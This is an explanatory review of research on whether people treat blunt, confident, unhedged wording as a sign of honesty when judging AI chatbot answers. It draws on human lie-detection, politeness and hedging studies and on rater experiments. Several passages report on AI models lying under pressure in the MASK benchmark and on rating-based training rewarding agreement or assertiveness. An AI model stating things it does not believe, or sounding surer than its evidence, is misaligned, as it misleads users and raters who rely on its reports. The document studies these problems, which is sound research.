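# Do people mistake blunt style for objectivity when judging AI honesty?

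## What raters are asked to judge, and how style can mislead them

Paid raters and ordinary users compare AI chatbots' answers, score them or mark their errors. Developers use these judgments to rank large language models, the systems that write the answers, and to train new ones. Researchers use the judgments to study trust and persuasion. Raters and users react to an answer's wording as well as its substance. A blunt answer, one that is short, plain and unapologetic, may seem honest or impartial to them for reasons that have little to do with either quality.

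Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to cut a spot of mould off a loaf and eat the rest. One answer reads: "No. Mould spreads below the surface. Throw the loaf out." Another reads: "What a shame about the loaf! I think the mould has probably spread below the surface, so it may be safest to throw it out." Both give the same reason and the same advice. When judging honesty, one reader might find the first answer straightforward and the second evasive, while another might think the second admits a doubt that the first hides. Neither reader can tell which is more honest, because honesty depends on whether an answer matches what its author believes, and the readers see only the answer.

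### Honesty, accuracy, neutrality and perceived objectivity

Honesty means saying what one believes and not trying to create a false impression, while accuracy means saying what is true. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early paper on standards for AI statements, calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if it states almost nothing false, and undeluded if it believes almost nothing false. A system is therefore honest but wrong when it sincerely reports a mistaken belief, and it can be dishonest but right when it tries to lie and is mistaken about the facts.

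Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as making a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Since the statement alone doesn't reveal the belief, they ask for each separately. One prompt puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press release, and three neutral prompts ask about the same fact. The model's statement counts as a lie if it doesn't match the belief given in its neutral answers. Accuracy depends only on whether the neutral answers match the truth. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at +.87 with accuracy and at −.60 with honesty.

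Whether language models have beliefs is contested. Ren and colleagues count a model's answer as a belief if the model gives that answer under no pressure to mislead and its answers to related questions agree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

Honesty also requires more than avoiding outright lies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, rules out false impressions created by selective emphasis or technically true statements. It also counts deliberately vague answers as dishonest when they are given to avoid controversy or placate someone. It still allows tact, as when someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether anything could have saved it. Claude should not claim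 that nothing could, but it may point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner lacked at the time and that grief reflects how much the owner cared. By this standard, the sympathy in the warm answer about the loaf does not make it less honest.

Neutrality means not favouring one side of a disputed question in content, selection or wording. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that nobody can achieve it fully, partly because an answer that looks neutral from one political position looks slanted from another. They also distinguish a single answer from the whole set of answers a system gives. A refusal to discuss a political question appears to take no side, but a system that refuses only one side's questions is biased, and a rater who sees a single refusal cannot detect that bias. Even a factual answer can favour one side. If someone asks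 how much of a budget should go to schools, a reply that gives only the current share may read as an endorsement of it.

Perceived objectivity is a reader's judgment that a source is impartial and guided by facts, whether or not it is. A reader can form this judgment from the text alone, but accuracy, neutrality and honesty are harder to check. Judging accuracy takes outside knowledge, although a contradiction within the text can reveal an error. Loaded words can reveal a lack of neutrality, but only a reader who already knows an argument can notice that it is missing. Honesty is the hardest to judge. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model's internal certainty, the probability it assigns to its own output, from its assertiveness, which is how confidently the text states its claims. Users see only the assertiveness,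 which the study found to be only weakly related to internal certainty.

### What the ratings record

A person can judge an AI answer in at least four ways: whether they like it, whether they believe it, whether they think its author is honest, and whether they think it is neutral. A style may raise one of these ratings and lower another, so it matters which one raters were asked to give.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected two kinds of judgment on the same answers. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten types of error each answer contained, including factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevance and refusal to answer. None of the ten concerned honesty. When the researchers used the errors to predict the overall scores,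 refusals lowered the scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

They also checked whether raters could judge each criterion separately. In the experiment, some answers were shown with the wrong prompt. This made them irrelevant but did not change their factual accuracy, which raters were instructed to judge in absolute terms. Raters still marked these answers down for factual errors. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their ratings on every criterion. If so, asking about one criterion does not by itself stop raters from judging the answer as a whole, and a "factuality" rating may still depend a good deal on how much they liked the answer.

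### Five features of bluntness

A blunt text is brief, plainly formatted and not very warm. It disagrees or criticises openly and uses few hedges, which are words or phrases such as "may" or "I think" that lower the stated certainty. Blunt people often combine these features, but a writer can use any of them without the others. For example, a long report full of headings can have no hedges, a two-line reply can be affectionate, and a friend can say "you're wrong" kindly.

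The features of a blunt style also don't all affect ratings in the same direction. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, which 1,396 people had rated on a scale of 1 to 100 in late 2023. They compared answers to the same prompt and held other measured features constant. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, and a similar increase in lists and headings was associated with a score 1.93 points higher. Language that refused a request or disclaimed ability as an AI was associated with a score 2.14 points lower. A blunt answer would therefore gain points for omitting disclaimers but lose them for being short and having few lists or headings.

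In the same data, phrases of warning or caveat were associated with almost no change in the ratings (0.05 points), so the penalty for refusals and disclaimers is poor evidence of a penalty for hedging. The figures are also only associations in answers that models happened to produce, half of them no longer than 57 words, and longer answers may have been better in ways that the researchers did not measure. Still, participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, as well as liking them more. The survey never asked participants how important length was to them, but on average they rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100.

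### Cue validity and cue use

Readers who cannot observe a quality infer it from something they can observe. Psychologists describe this inference with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. In this model, how well a visible feature, or cue, predicts the hidden quality (its validity) can differ widely from how much judges rely on it (its use).

In an invented example, raters read 100 confident answers and 100 hedged ones, and 70 answers in each group are true. The raters call 80 of the confident answers true and 60 of the hedged ones. Confidence has no validity as a sign of truth here, but it raises the share of answers called true by 20 percentage points. Although the raters call the correct total of 140 answers true, they must have accepted at least 10 false confident answers and rejected at least 10 true hedged ones.

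The same 20-point effect can be reasonable if the facts are different. The rows below are also invented, and in each one the raters behave exactly as before.

| True among 100 confident answers | True among 100 hedged answers | What the raters' 20-point gap amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | Reliance on a cue with no validity |
| 80 | 60 | Reliance that matches the cue's validity |
| 85 | 55 | Too little reliance on a useful cue |
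| 60 | 80 | Reliance on a cue that points the wrong way |

A gap in ratings between confident and hedged answers is therefore not enough to show bias. Researchers also need to know how often the answers in each group were true, but many studies of AI answers collect only the ratings.

In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, a study of lies between people, Hartwig and Bond (2011) pooled 153 samples of speakers whose truthfulness other people had judged, and compared the results with earlier data on how liars behave. The amount of detail in a statement correlated at −.20 with lying and −.37 with being judged a liar. Sounding uncertain or unassertive correlated at .14 with lying and .43 with being judged a liar. The judges had the direction right for both cues. The stronger correlations with being judged a liar do not prove that the judges relied too heavily on these cues, since people with only weak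 cues have to rely on something.

Under a simplifying assumption about errors, the lens model also expresses accuracy, the correlation between judged and actual lying, as the product of three quantities: how well the cues predict lying, how well the same cues predict the judgments, and how closely the two sets of predictions match. If the first is near zero, so is accuracy, however sensible the judges are. Hartwig and Bond found that the two sets of predictions matched very closely, and concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues. Lies are hard to detect because lying produces few cues. This fits the finding in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a synthesis of 206 documents, that people sort lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

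Those validities come from human speakers and may not carry over to other kinds of text. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a test in which language models, which developers also use as raters, judged whether reviews were truthful. After the later stages of training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, though this cue had almost no validity in that collection (.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue at −.33. A judge who has learned that honest people give details may apply the lesson where it no longer holds, and a chatbot can easily produce detail or sound confident.

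### Why a hedge is more than style

The two answers about the loaf do not make quite the same claim. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) follows a common division of an assertion into its content, the proposition put forward, and its force, the way the speaker commits to that proposition. "I think" weakens the commitment without changing the proposition, while "frankly" marks a statement as direct without weakening either. Some words, such as "probably", can affect either the content or the force, depending on the conversation. If someone asks who left the party, "Jane probably left" offers Jane's leaving as the answer, with reduced commitment. If someone asks who *probably* left, the same words state a probability, and the speaker fully commits to it.

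In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that a bare statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true. A hedge cancels that signal, so the listener has grounds only for a weaker attitude towards the statement, and the speaker takes responsibility for less. Even when the proposition stays the same, the hedge gives the listener information about the speaker's epistemic position, and in that broader sense it is part of what the answer claims.

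A researcher who deletes the hedges from an answer changes its meaning as well as its style. If the evidence supports only "probably", the edited answer overclaims. Raters who then believe it more may be trusting it too much, but they are responding to a stronger claim, so the study has not isolated the effect of style. Adding or removing "frankly" would come closer to changing style alone.

Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously and with uncertainty or with authority, and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to shorten the answers, which left fewer factual claims to get wrong. To account for part of this, the researchers set refusals aside and checked a subset of answers for errors themselves. They could then compare the raters'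 judgments with their own, although they still could not isolate the effect of tone.

Heeding hedges can also help people reject wrong answers. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers attached hedges to exactly the answers an AI system had got wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones did not change significantly. The researchers then placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, and 69% of the hedges were on errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of that size. An experiment that removes hedges may therefore remove a useful warning or a nearly useless one, depending on the model.

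### From choices to training

Much of the data that shapes chatbots is simpler than the ratings above. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use records of these choices, known as preference data, to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score based on the prompt. Training adjusts this model until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. The preference data doesn't include the raters' reasons. Someone who picks the blunt answer about the loaf because it is correct leaves the same record as someone who picks it because it sounds sure, and the reward model can learn from any feature that the chosen answers tend to share.

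## Why blunt people seem honest

Raters judge chatbots with habits they formed judging people, and the expectation that they will mistake a blunt answer for an honest one rests largely on research about human speakers. The studies cover harsh reviews, impolite labels, swearing and confident testimony. Few measured whether participants thought the speaker was honest. Most measured whether the speaker seemed intelligent, credible or hard to influence, and these judgments are not always correlated.

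### Harsh reviewers

In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile tested whether critics seem smarter than admirers. According to the journalist Clive Thompson, in an account reposted by The Dish (2014), she took excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same reviewer, removed the reviewer's name, and edited each excerpt into a positive and a negative version. She then asked 55 students to judge the reviewer's intelligence. They thought the negative reviewer was smarter "by a lot", as Amabile told Thompson, but also less warm and more cruel.

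Amabile's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, reports that readers rated harsh reviewers as more intelligent, competent and expert than positive ones, even when independent judges had found the positive review better and more forceful. Readers were therefore not simply rewarding better writing. But someone can have all of these qualities and still be dishonest.

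Harshness may also be a poor sign of ability. In a chapter of Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller's *Creativity at Work* (2020), Justin Berg describes an earlier paper by Amabile and Glazebrook. People in that research judged others' work more harshly if the researchers had made them feel insecure about their intellect, or if they expected a higher-status audience. A harsh review can thus be an attempt to impress. In Berg's own study, circus professionals predicted how audiences would receive new acts. Those who created acts liked their colleagues' work more than managers did and predicted its success more accurately. Managers did no better than laypeople. Creators and managers differ in more than harshness, so the comparison does not show that liking the acts caused the better predictions.

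Harshness does not always make reviewers seem more credible. *Are Critics More Credible?* (Kim and Goodman, 2023) describes twelve studies in which people rated the credibility, a combination of expertise and trustworthiness, of someone who had reviewed a product or service. In the first study, 347 students gave an average rating of 3.60 to a reviewer who gave a blender one star, and 4.31 to one who gave it five. Negative reviewers had lower overall averages in every study, although in one the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The gap remained when the researchers raised the possibility of fake reviews, which could be expected to make criticism look more sincere than praise.

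Kim and Goodman attribute the result to readers' expectations. Most online reviews are favourable, so a bad one is a surprise, and readers find it easier to doubt the reviewer than to change their minds about the product. The researchers tested this on 372 students, using things people expect to like (batteries and chocolates) and things they expect to dislike (public parking and the vehicle licensing office). Negative reviewers scored 3.94 and positive ones 4.61 when reviewing things people expect to like, compared with 4.21 and 4.24 for things people expect to dislike.

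This study shows that criticism can make a reviewer less credible. Even when readers expected criticism, they found the critical reviewer only as credible as the favorable one. The study was not a replication of Amabile's experiments, since shoppers' star ratings differ a good deal from professional book reviews.

### Politically incorrect speakers

Studies of political language are more closely related to honesty. Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino (2019), in *Tell It Like It Is*, define political correctness as using language or behaviour to seem sensitive to others' feelings, especially those of people who seem socially disadvantaged. In nine experiments, they compared speakers who used polite and impolite language, usually about a social group. They mainly measured "authenticity", defined narrowly as how little other people's opinions and expectations seemed to influence the speaker. This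 differs from honesty because someone who is hard to influence can still lie.

The cleanest of these experiments changed only the label. Each of 305 adults read one statement by a senator, who spoke of either "undocumented immigrants" or "illegal immigrants", or used a similar pair of labels for one of two other groups. Participants rated the polite senator as easier to influence than the impolite one (4.46 against 3.77 on a seven-point scale) and warmer (4.31 against 3.60), but about equally competent. A later experiment added politicians described only by a short biography. Impolite politicians seemed harder to influence than these, while polite ones did not differ from them reliably. Rude labels therefore seem to make a politician look more independent, while polite labels seem to have little effect on that impression.

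Only the first experiment, with 415 adults, included a trust scale with items about honesty, such as whether the senator "seems honest". Participants overall rated the polite senator as more trustworthy, but conservatives gave the impolite senator 4.64 and the polite one 3.75. The senators' statements differed in opinion as well as wording. One praised immigrants as hard workers, and the other warned against foreigners taking jobs from "real Americans", so the trust ratings may reflect agreement as much as style.

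Listeners' sympathy for the people being discussed also matters. When a speaker insulted groups that conservatives tend to care about, for example by calling poor white people "white trash", the usual political pattern reversed. Liberals then saw the speaker as more authentic and less cold than conservatives did.

Another experiment compared polite and impolite statements by the same writer. Rosenblum and colleagues asked 59 people to write down their true opinions on several topics, once politely and once impolitely. They then showed 358 readers pairs of statements by the same writer, presented as the words of two different senators. Readers rated the impolite senator as less easily influenced (3.43 against 3.83), although the writers themselves had felt more authentic when writing politely (5.54 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). Readers also thought the impolite senator colder and less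 competent, and only 20% chose that senator over the polite one to defend the position against party leaders.

In the last experiment, about 500 pairs of people who disagreed about federal funding for historically Black churches debated it in a 15-minute online chat. The researchers secretly instructed one partner in each pair to use either polite or impolite language. Afterwards, the other partners thought they had persuaded polite debaters more than impolite ones, but the polite debaters did not report changing their minds significantly more. Rosenblum concludes in a university news article, Counts (2019), *Study shows the social benefits of political incorrectness*, that polite speakers seemed more persuadable, "though in reality they weren't".

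The evidence for an illusion is a little weaker than that. Polite debaters seemed significantly more persuadable but did not report being significantly more persuaded, and a direct test of the difference between those two effects was inconclusive. Their partners also reported being more persuaded, so seeming easy to persuade did not make polite debaters less convincing.

The authors have since corrected the paper. Other researchers had alleged data fraud in other work by Gino, and many of her co-authors then audited the papers they had written with her. Schroeder states on this paper's Many Co-Authors page, *Living #20*, that Gino did not collect or analyse any of its data and that the raw data exist for every study. The audit found two errors. The paper misreported two averages and their standard deviations in the experiment on insulted groups, and some survey answers in the debate experiment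 were matched to the wrong chat partners. According to Schroeder, neither error changes the interpretation or statistical significance of the results. The journal had posted the correction by March 2024.

### Do people who swear lie less?

If blunt people really were more honest, bluntness would be a valid cue for listeners to trust. Feldman, Lian and colleagues (2017) argued for a similar link, between swearing and honesty, in *Frankly, We Do Give a Damn*. In their first study, of 276 participants, those who swore more scored lower on a lie scale, a questionnaire meant to detect people who present themselves as better than they are. The second study covered about 75,000 Facebook users. Those who swore more also used more of the language that earlier research had linked to honesty, such as the pronouns "I" and "me", according to *Swear word*, a University of Cambridge press release. The third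 study compared the 50 US states and found higher integrity where people swore more, according to the paper's abstract.

Reinout de Vries and colleagues disputed the first study in a comment, *Honest People Tend to Use Less—Not More—Profanity* (2018), objecting to how it interpreted a lie scale. Such scales ask about small faults that nearly everyone has, such as breaking a promise or taking someone else's property. Feldman and colleagues treated people who deny these faults as liars. But some people who deny them are telling the truth, so an honest person can also score high. De Vries and colleagues argued that in ordinary research settings the scores mostly reflect real good conduct. They also reported that people rated as honest in questionnaires and by acquaintances tend to swear less.

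On this reading, someone who cares little for social rules may swear, break small promises, and readily admit to breaking them. The lie scale counts that admission as honesty, which would explain the original correlation. But the admission doesn't show whether the person would deceive anyone about something important. Feldman and colleagues themselves warned against inferring that people who swear are less likely to do seriously unethical things, as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Well, Son of a Biscuit*.

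The other two studies are also indirect. First-person pronouns are not a reliable sign of honesty across settings, and they were more common in the false reviews in the collection used in *Represented but misread*. A correlation between states need not hold between people, since the people who swear in a state may not be the ones responsible for its good integrity score. The evidence that swearing is a valid cue to honesty is therefore weak, and neither side asked whether listeners believe people who swear.

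### Confidence and an honest manner

Confidence is another part of bluntness, and people take it mainly as a sign of knowledge. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, and Paul Price and Eric Stone tested it in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004). Their participants compared two invented financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's moderate probabilities fitted the outcomes well, while the other's were more extreme and overconfident. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to see that adviser as more knowledgeable.

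Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is often sensible. People who know a subject well can usually be more definite about it than people who don't, so if speakers report their uncertainty sincerely, their confidence is evidence of how much they know. It stops being evidence when speakers sound sure regardless of what they know.

Listeners penalise misplaced confidence when they can see it. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge witnesses in mock legal cases. At first, when participants had only confidence to go by, they found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that the witness had made a mistake, which hurt the witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. A witness who had expressed doubt on that point could end up more credible than one who had been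 sure throughout. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people judge calibration, the match between a speaker's confidence and accuracy, once they have something to judge it by.

The nearest evidence on honesty itself is Timothy Levine and colleagues' *Sender Demeanor* (2011), which found that some people look honest and others look dishonest, largely regardless of whether they are telling the truth. The researchers chose which recorded interviews people judged. Judges presumably used the same method each time, but they did much better than chance when the honest-looking speakers were truthful and the dishonest-looking ones were lying, and much worse than chance when this was reversed.

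Judges trusted a manner that was only partly blunt. Believable speakers seemed confident and composed, but also friendly and engaged. Less believable speakers hesitated and sounded unsure, which fits the strong link that Hartwig and Bond found between sounding uncertain and being judged a liar. A cold speaker who doesn't hedge sounds confident but lacks the friendliness that judges also trusted.

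### Why breaking a norm looks sincere

The usual explanation is that blunt people seem honest because they risk disapproval by being rude. A listener who can see no other reason for taking that risk concludes that the speaker is saying what they think. Listeners learn little from polite words, because speakers have a reason to use them to win approval whatever they privately think. We trust an embarrassing admission more than a boast for much the same reason.

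Rosenblum and colleagues tried to test part of this explanation with the paired statements. They report that readers found the impolite statements less strategic, and that this statistically accounted for the speaker's apparent independence. But in the paper's averages, the impolite statements scored higher on being strategic (4.74 against 4.10). Either the table or the description seems to contain a mistake, so the result is weak support for the explanation.

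The inference from bluntness to honesty also depends on bluntness actually hurting the speaker. In the first experiment on senators, conservatives said they were more willing to vote for, listen to or otherwise support the impolite senator than the polite one (3.84 against 2.86). They were also more inclined than other participants to read the senator's rudeness as authenticity, even though it won their support. A politician who understood this could be rude for effect. Many speakers may not understand it, since only 22 of the 100 people whom Rosenblum and colleagues asked expected polite labels to make them seem less authentic.

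This mechanism also doesn't explain every finding. Confidence doesn't break any rule of politeness, and Amabile's harsh reviewers may have seemed clever because readers associate expertise with high standards. Shoppers who gave one-star reviews did break a norm, but they lost credibility for it. One difference is that a run of five-star reviews is evidence that a blender is good, as well as a custom among reviewers, so a critic who disagrees may look mistaken. A senator who says "illegal immigrants" breaks only a custom about words.

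### When an instruction sets the tone

Most of the reasons for inferring honesty from bluntness don't apply to a chatbot. A developer can instruct the model in one line to be direct and leave out pleasantries, and its answers on every subject may become blunter. The model takes no social risk by complying, and it can state something it does not believe as easily in a blunt style as in a polite one. Its tone reflects the instruction and is little evidence that it has decided to speak its mind on a particular question.

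The debate experiment is a close human parallel. The researchers assigned each debater's manner, so it could not reveal how open-minded the debater already was. The debaters' partners, who did not know about the instructions, still drew conclusions from it. Chatbot users could know that a company chooses its product's tone, and this might make them more cautious. To test this, an experiment would have to tell some users and not others.

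A version of this inference may still hold for chatbots. If training on human ratings rewards a chatbot for agreeing with users, it is under a pressure similar to the one on people to be polite. When it tells a user they are wrong despite that pressure, the disagreement itself gives the user some information, even if the chatbot phrases it kindly. The disagreement is less informative if the developer has instructed the chatbot to push back whatever the user says.

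An instruction about tone can also change the substance of answers. When Hosking and colleagues asked for caution, they got many more refusals. A particular model's blunt answers might therefore be more accurate than its gentle ones, or less, and users would have trouble finding out which. Tenney's participants stopped favouring the confident witness because someone showed them the mistake, but a person who asks a chatbot about a mouldy loaf will seldom learn whether the answer was right.

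## Confident wording and hedges

If a chatbot states a wrong answer flatly, the wording gives the user no reason to check it, while hedging a right answer may lead the user to waste time checking it or even reject it. Most experiments on confident wording therefore measure whether people accept an answer and which errors they miss. Fewer measure whether people like the answer or want to use the system, and hardly any measure whether it seems honest.

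### An early test with hidden instructions

When Hosking and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023, they knew of no earlier work on how tone sways people who evaluate language models. They asked five models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added style instructions that they hid from the raters. In one version, they told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it did not know the topic. In another, they told it to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. In two more, they asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline version had no style instruction.

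This produced 1,500 answers. Separate groups of crowdworkers again scored overall quality and marked errors, and a third group rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Their judgments of factual errors differed widely from the crowdworkers'.

| Style instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
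|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers missed errors in every style, but they missed the most in assertive answers, where they marked about one error for every eleven that the researchers found. They marked about one in five at baseline and more than half in cautious answers. Compared with the baseline, crowdworkers marked more errors in cautious answers, while the researchers found fewer. In these answers, confident wording was a sign of more errors, but the crowdworkers treated it as a sign of accuracy.

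The crowdworkers also missed repetition, reporting it in only 1.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Noticing repetition takes no outside knowledge, so this looks more like the effect of a good first impression than of a belief that a confident author knows the subject. Complex language might also suggest expertise, but it did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

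Haste may explain part of the gap. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven types of error in two answers. People with more time, or more at stake, might be harder to sway.

The researchers had a hypothesis about the result and acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased, so those labels are an imperfect standard. If they spread their 300 examples evenly over the five versions, each percentage rests on about 60 answers, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven answers. Leaving out the extra refusals under the cautious instruction made little difference to the conclusions, but a model that refuses more often has probably changed in other ways too.

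In one published example, Llama 2, a model from Meta, was asked how to make sloe gin. Under the assertive instruction, it called the drink a delicious classic and said it would be "delighted" to help. Under the cautious instruction, it expressed concern about encouraging illegal activity and gave no recipe. The assertive answer was therefore warmer and more helpful as well as more confident. The experiment did not test a blunt answer, which would have given only the recipe.

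Hosking and colleagues also found that assertiveness and overall quality correlated at .68. They could not tell whether assertive wording raised the quality scores or good answers came across as assertive. This is harder to separate because they asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. A well-argued answer would score high on that and might deserve a high quality score too.

Hosking and colleagues' finding on training is more tentative still, and they call the evidence preliminary. For a given quality score, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models. Command 52B, which Cohere trained on preference scores without RLHF, was the least assertive for its quality. Reward models that penalise hedges could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the two companies' models.

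The researchers found factual errors in a fifth of the five models' ordinary answers, but all five models are now old, so that error rate is a poor guide to today's systems. People's reactions to tone may have changed less, and later experiments have tested those reactions with smaller changes in wording.

### Opening words without an answer

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested the effect of wording alone. They showed people a hard geography question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", without the answer. Participants then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese, and each person answered half the questions in that language and half in English.

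Participants relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied even more on plain openings, such as "The answer is". Plain openings are closer to blunt speech, since a blunt speaker tends to leave out "I'm certain" as well as "I think". The greater reliance on them also fits van Elswyk's argument that a bare statement already signals knowledge.

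*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier study with Zhou as first author, measured how often people relied on individual English phrases. They relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and "I am certain it's" 96%. These figures are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments for each phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that.

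The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Participants relied on every kind of marked opening, including hedged ones, more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a hedge may be a weaker sign of doubt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also hedged more in Japanese than in English when the researchers prompted it to express its confidence. The extra hedging did little to protect users, because they discounted it.

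Rathi and colleagues estimated the harm by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded answers by how often those answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, the risk was about 7.5% in English (66% times 11%) and 11.7% in Japanese. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, it was 55% in Japanese.

"Overrely" describes how people treated Llama 3.1 8B better than how they treated GPT-4o. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right about 89% of the time, but people relied on strong wording only 66% of the time, so if anything they trusted it too little. Llama 3.1 8B's strongly worded Japanese answers were right only 30% of the time, while people relied on such wording 79% of the time. These comparisons are loose because the accuracy rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. Still, the same level of trust can be too low for one model and far too high for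 another, and the participants did not know which model they were dealing with.

A model's own hedges may not help users much either. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that the hedges of most models they tested were a poor guide to which answers were right, although careful prompts improved the hedges.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Users normally see the whole answer and can check it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) recreated these conditions with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers were right.

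One group saw answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For a third group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
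|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person hedges made a statistically significant difference to all four measures. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement, accuracy and confidence, which could be due to chance. When the researchers compared the two hedged groups directly, only the wish to use the system differed significantly, so the results don't show that first-person hedges work better on the other measures.

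Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group gives a different result. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. In the first-person group the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the system, and so its other answers too, while "it's not clear" makes them doubt only that answer. Participants' written comments afterwards fit this explanation. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

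Hedges placed at random improved accuracy, apparently by making people check the AI's answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Checking usually confirms a right answer and may expose a wrong one. First-person hedges lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% where the AI was right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% where it was wrong. Impersonal hedges had larger effects in both cases, lowering accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% and raising it from 32.8% to 48.0%. The yes-or-no format also helped, because anyone who rejected a wrong answer had only the right one left.

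Random hedges could do more harm than good if the AI were more accurate. If those estimates held, first-person hedges would lower people's overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, and impersonal hedges would do so above about 57%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis. They also apply only to hedges unrelated to the AI's errors, unlike the well-placed ones in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*.

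### Planted errors in explanations

Confident wording can also appear in a chatbot's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image and a short text about a moral situation, with an AI's verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable and its step-by-step explanation. Most of the explanations contained a planted error: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers then edited individual words to make some explanations hedged ("might", "perhaps") and others confident ("definitely", "obvious"), and left the rest neutral. These edits changed the tone much more narrowly than Hosking and colleagues' instructions did.

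When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 50.4% of people who read hedged wording said yes, compared with 47.0% for neutral and 40.5% for confident wording. Agreement with the AI's verdict hardly varied with the wording (3.70, 3.85 and 3.78 on a seven-point scale), nor did trust in the AI to make similar judgments (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70).

Some of the ten-percentage-point drop in reported errors may be false alarms that confident wording prevented, rather than real errors that it hid. Readers noticed 39.4% of the missing steps, 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, an average of about 58%. The figures for each tone are lower, so they seem to include readers of sound explanations, 15.5% of whom also reported an error. Confident wording had its clearest effect on missing steps, which leave no suspicious sentence for readers to notice.

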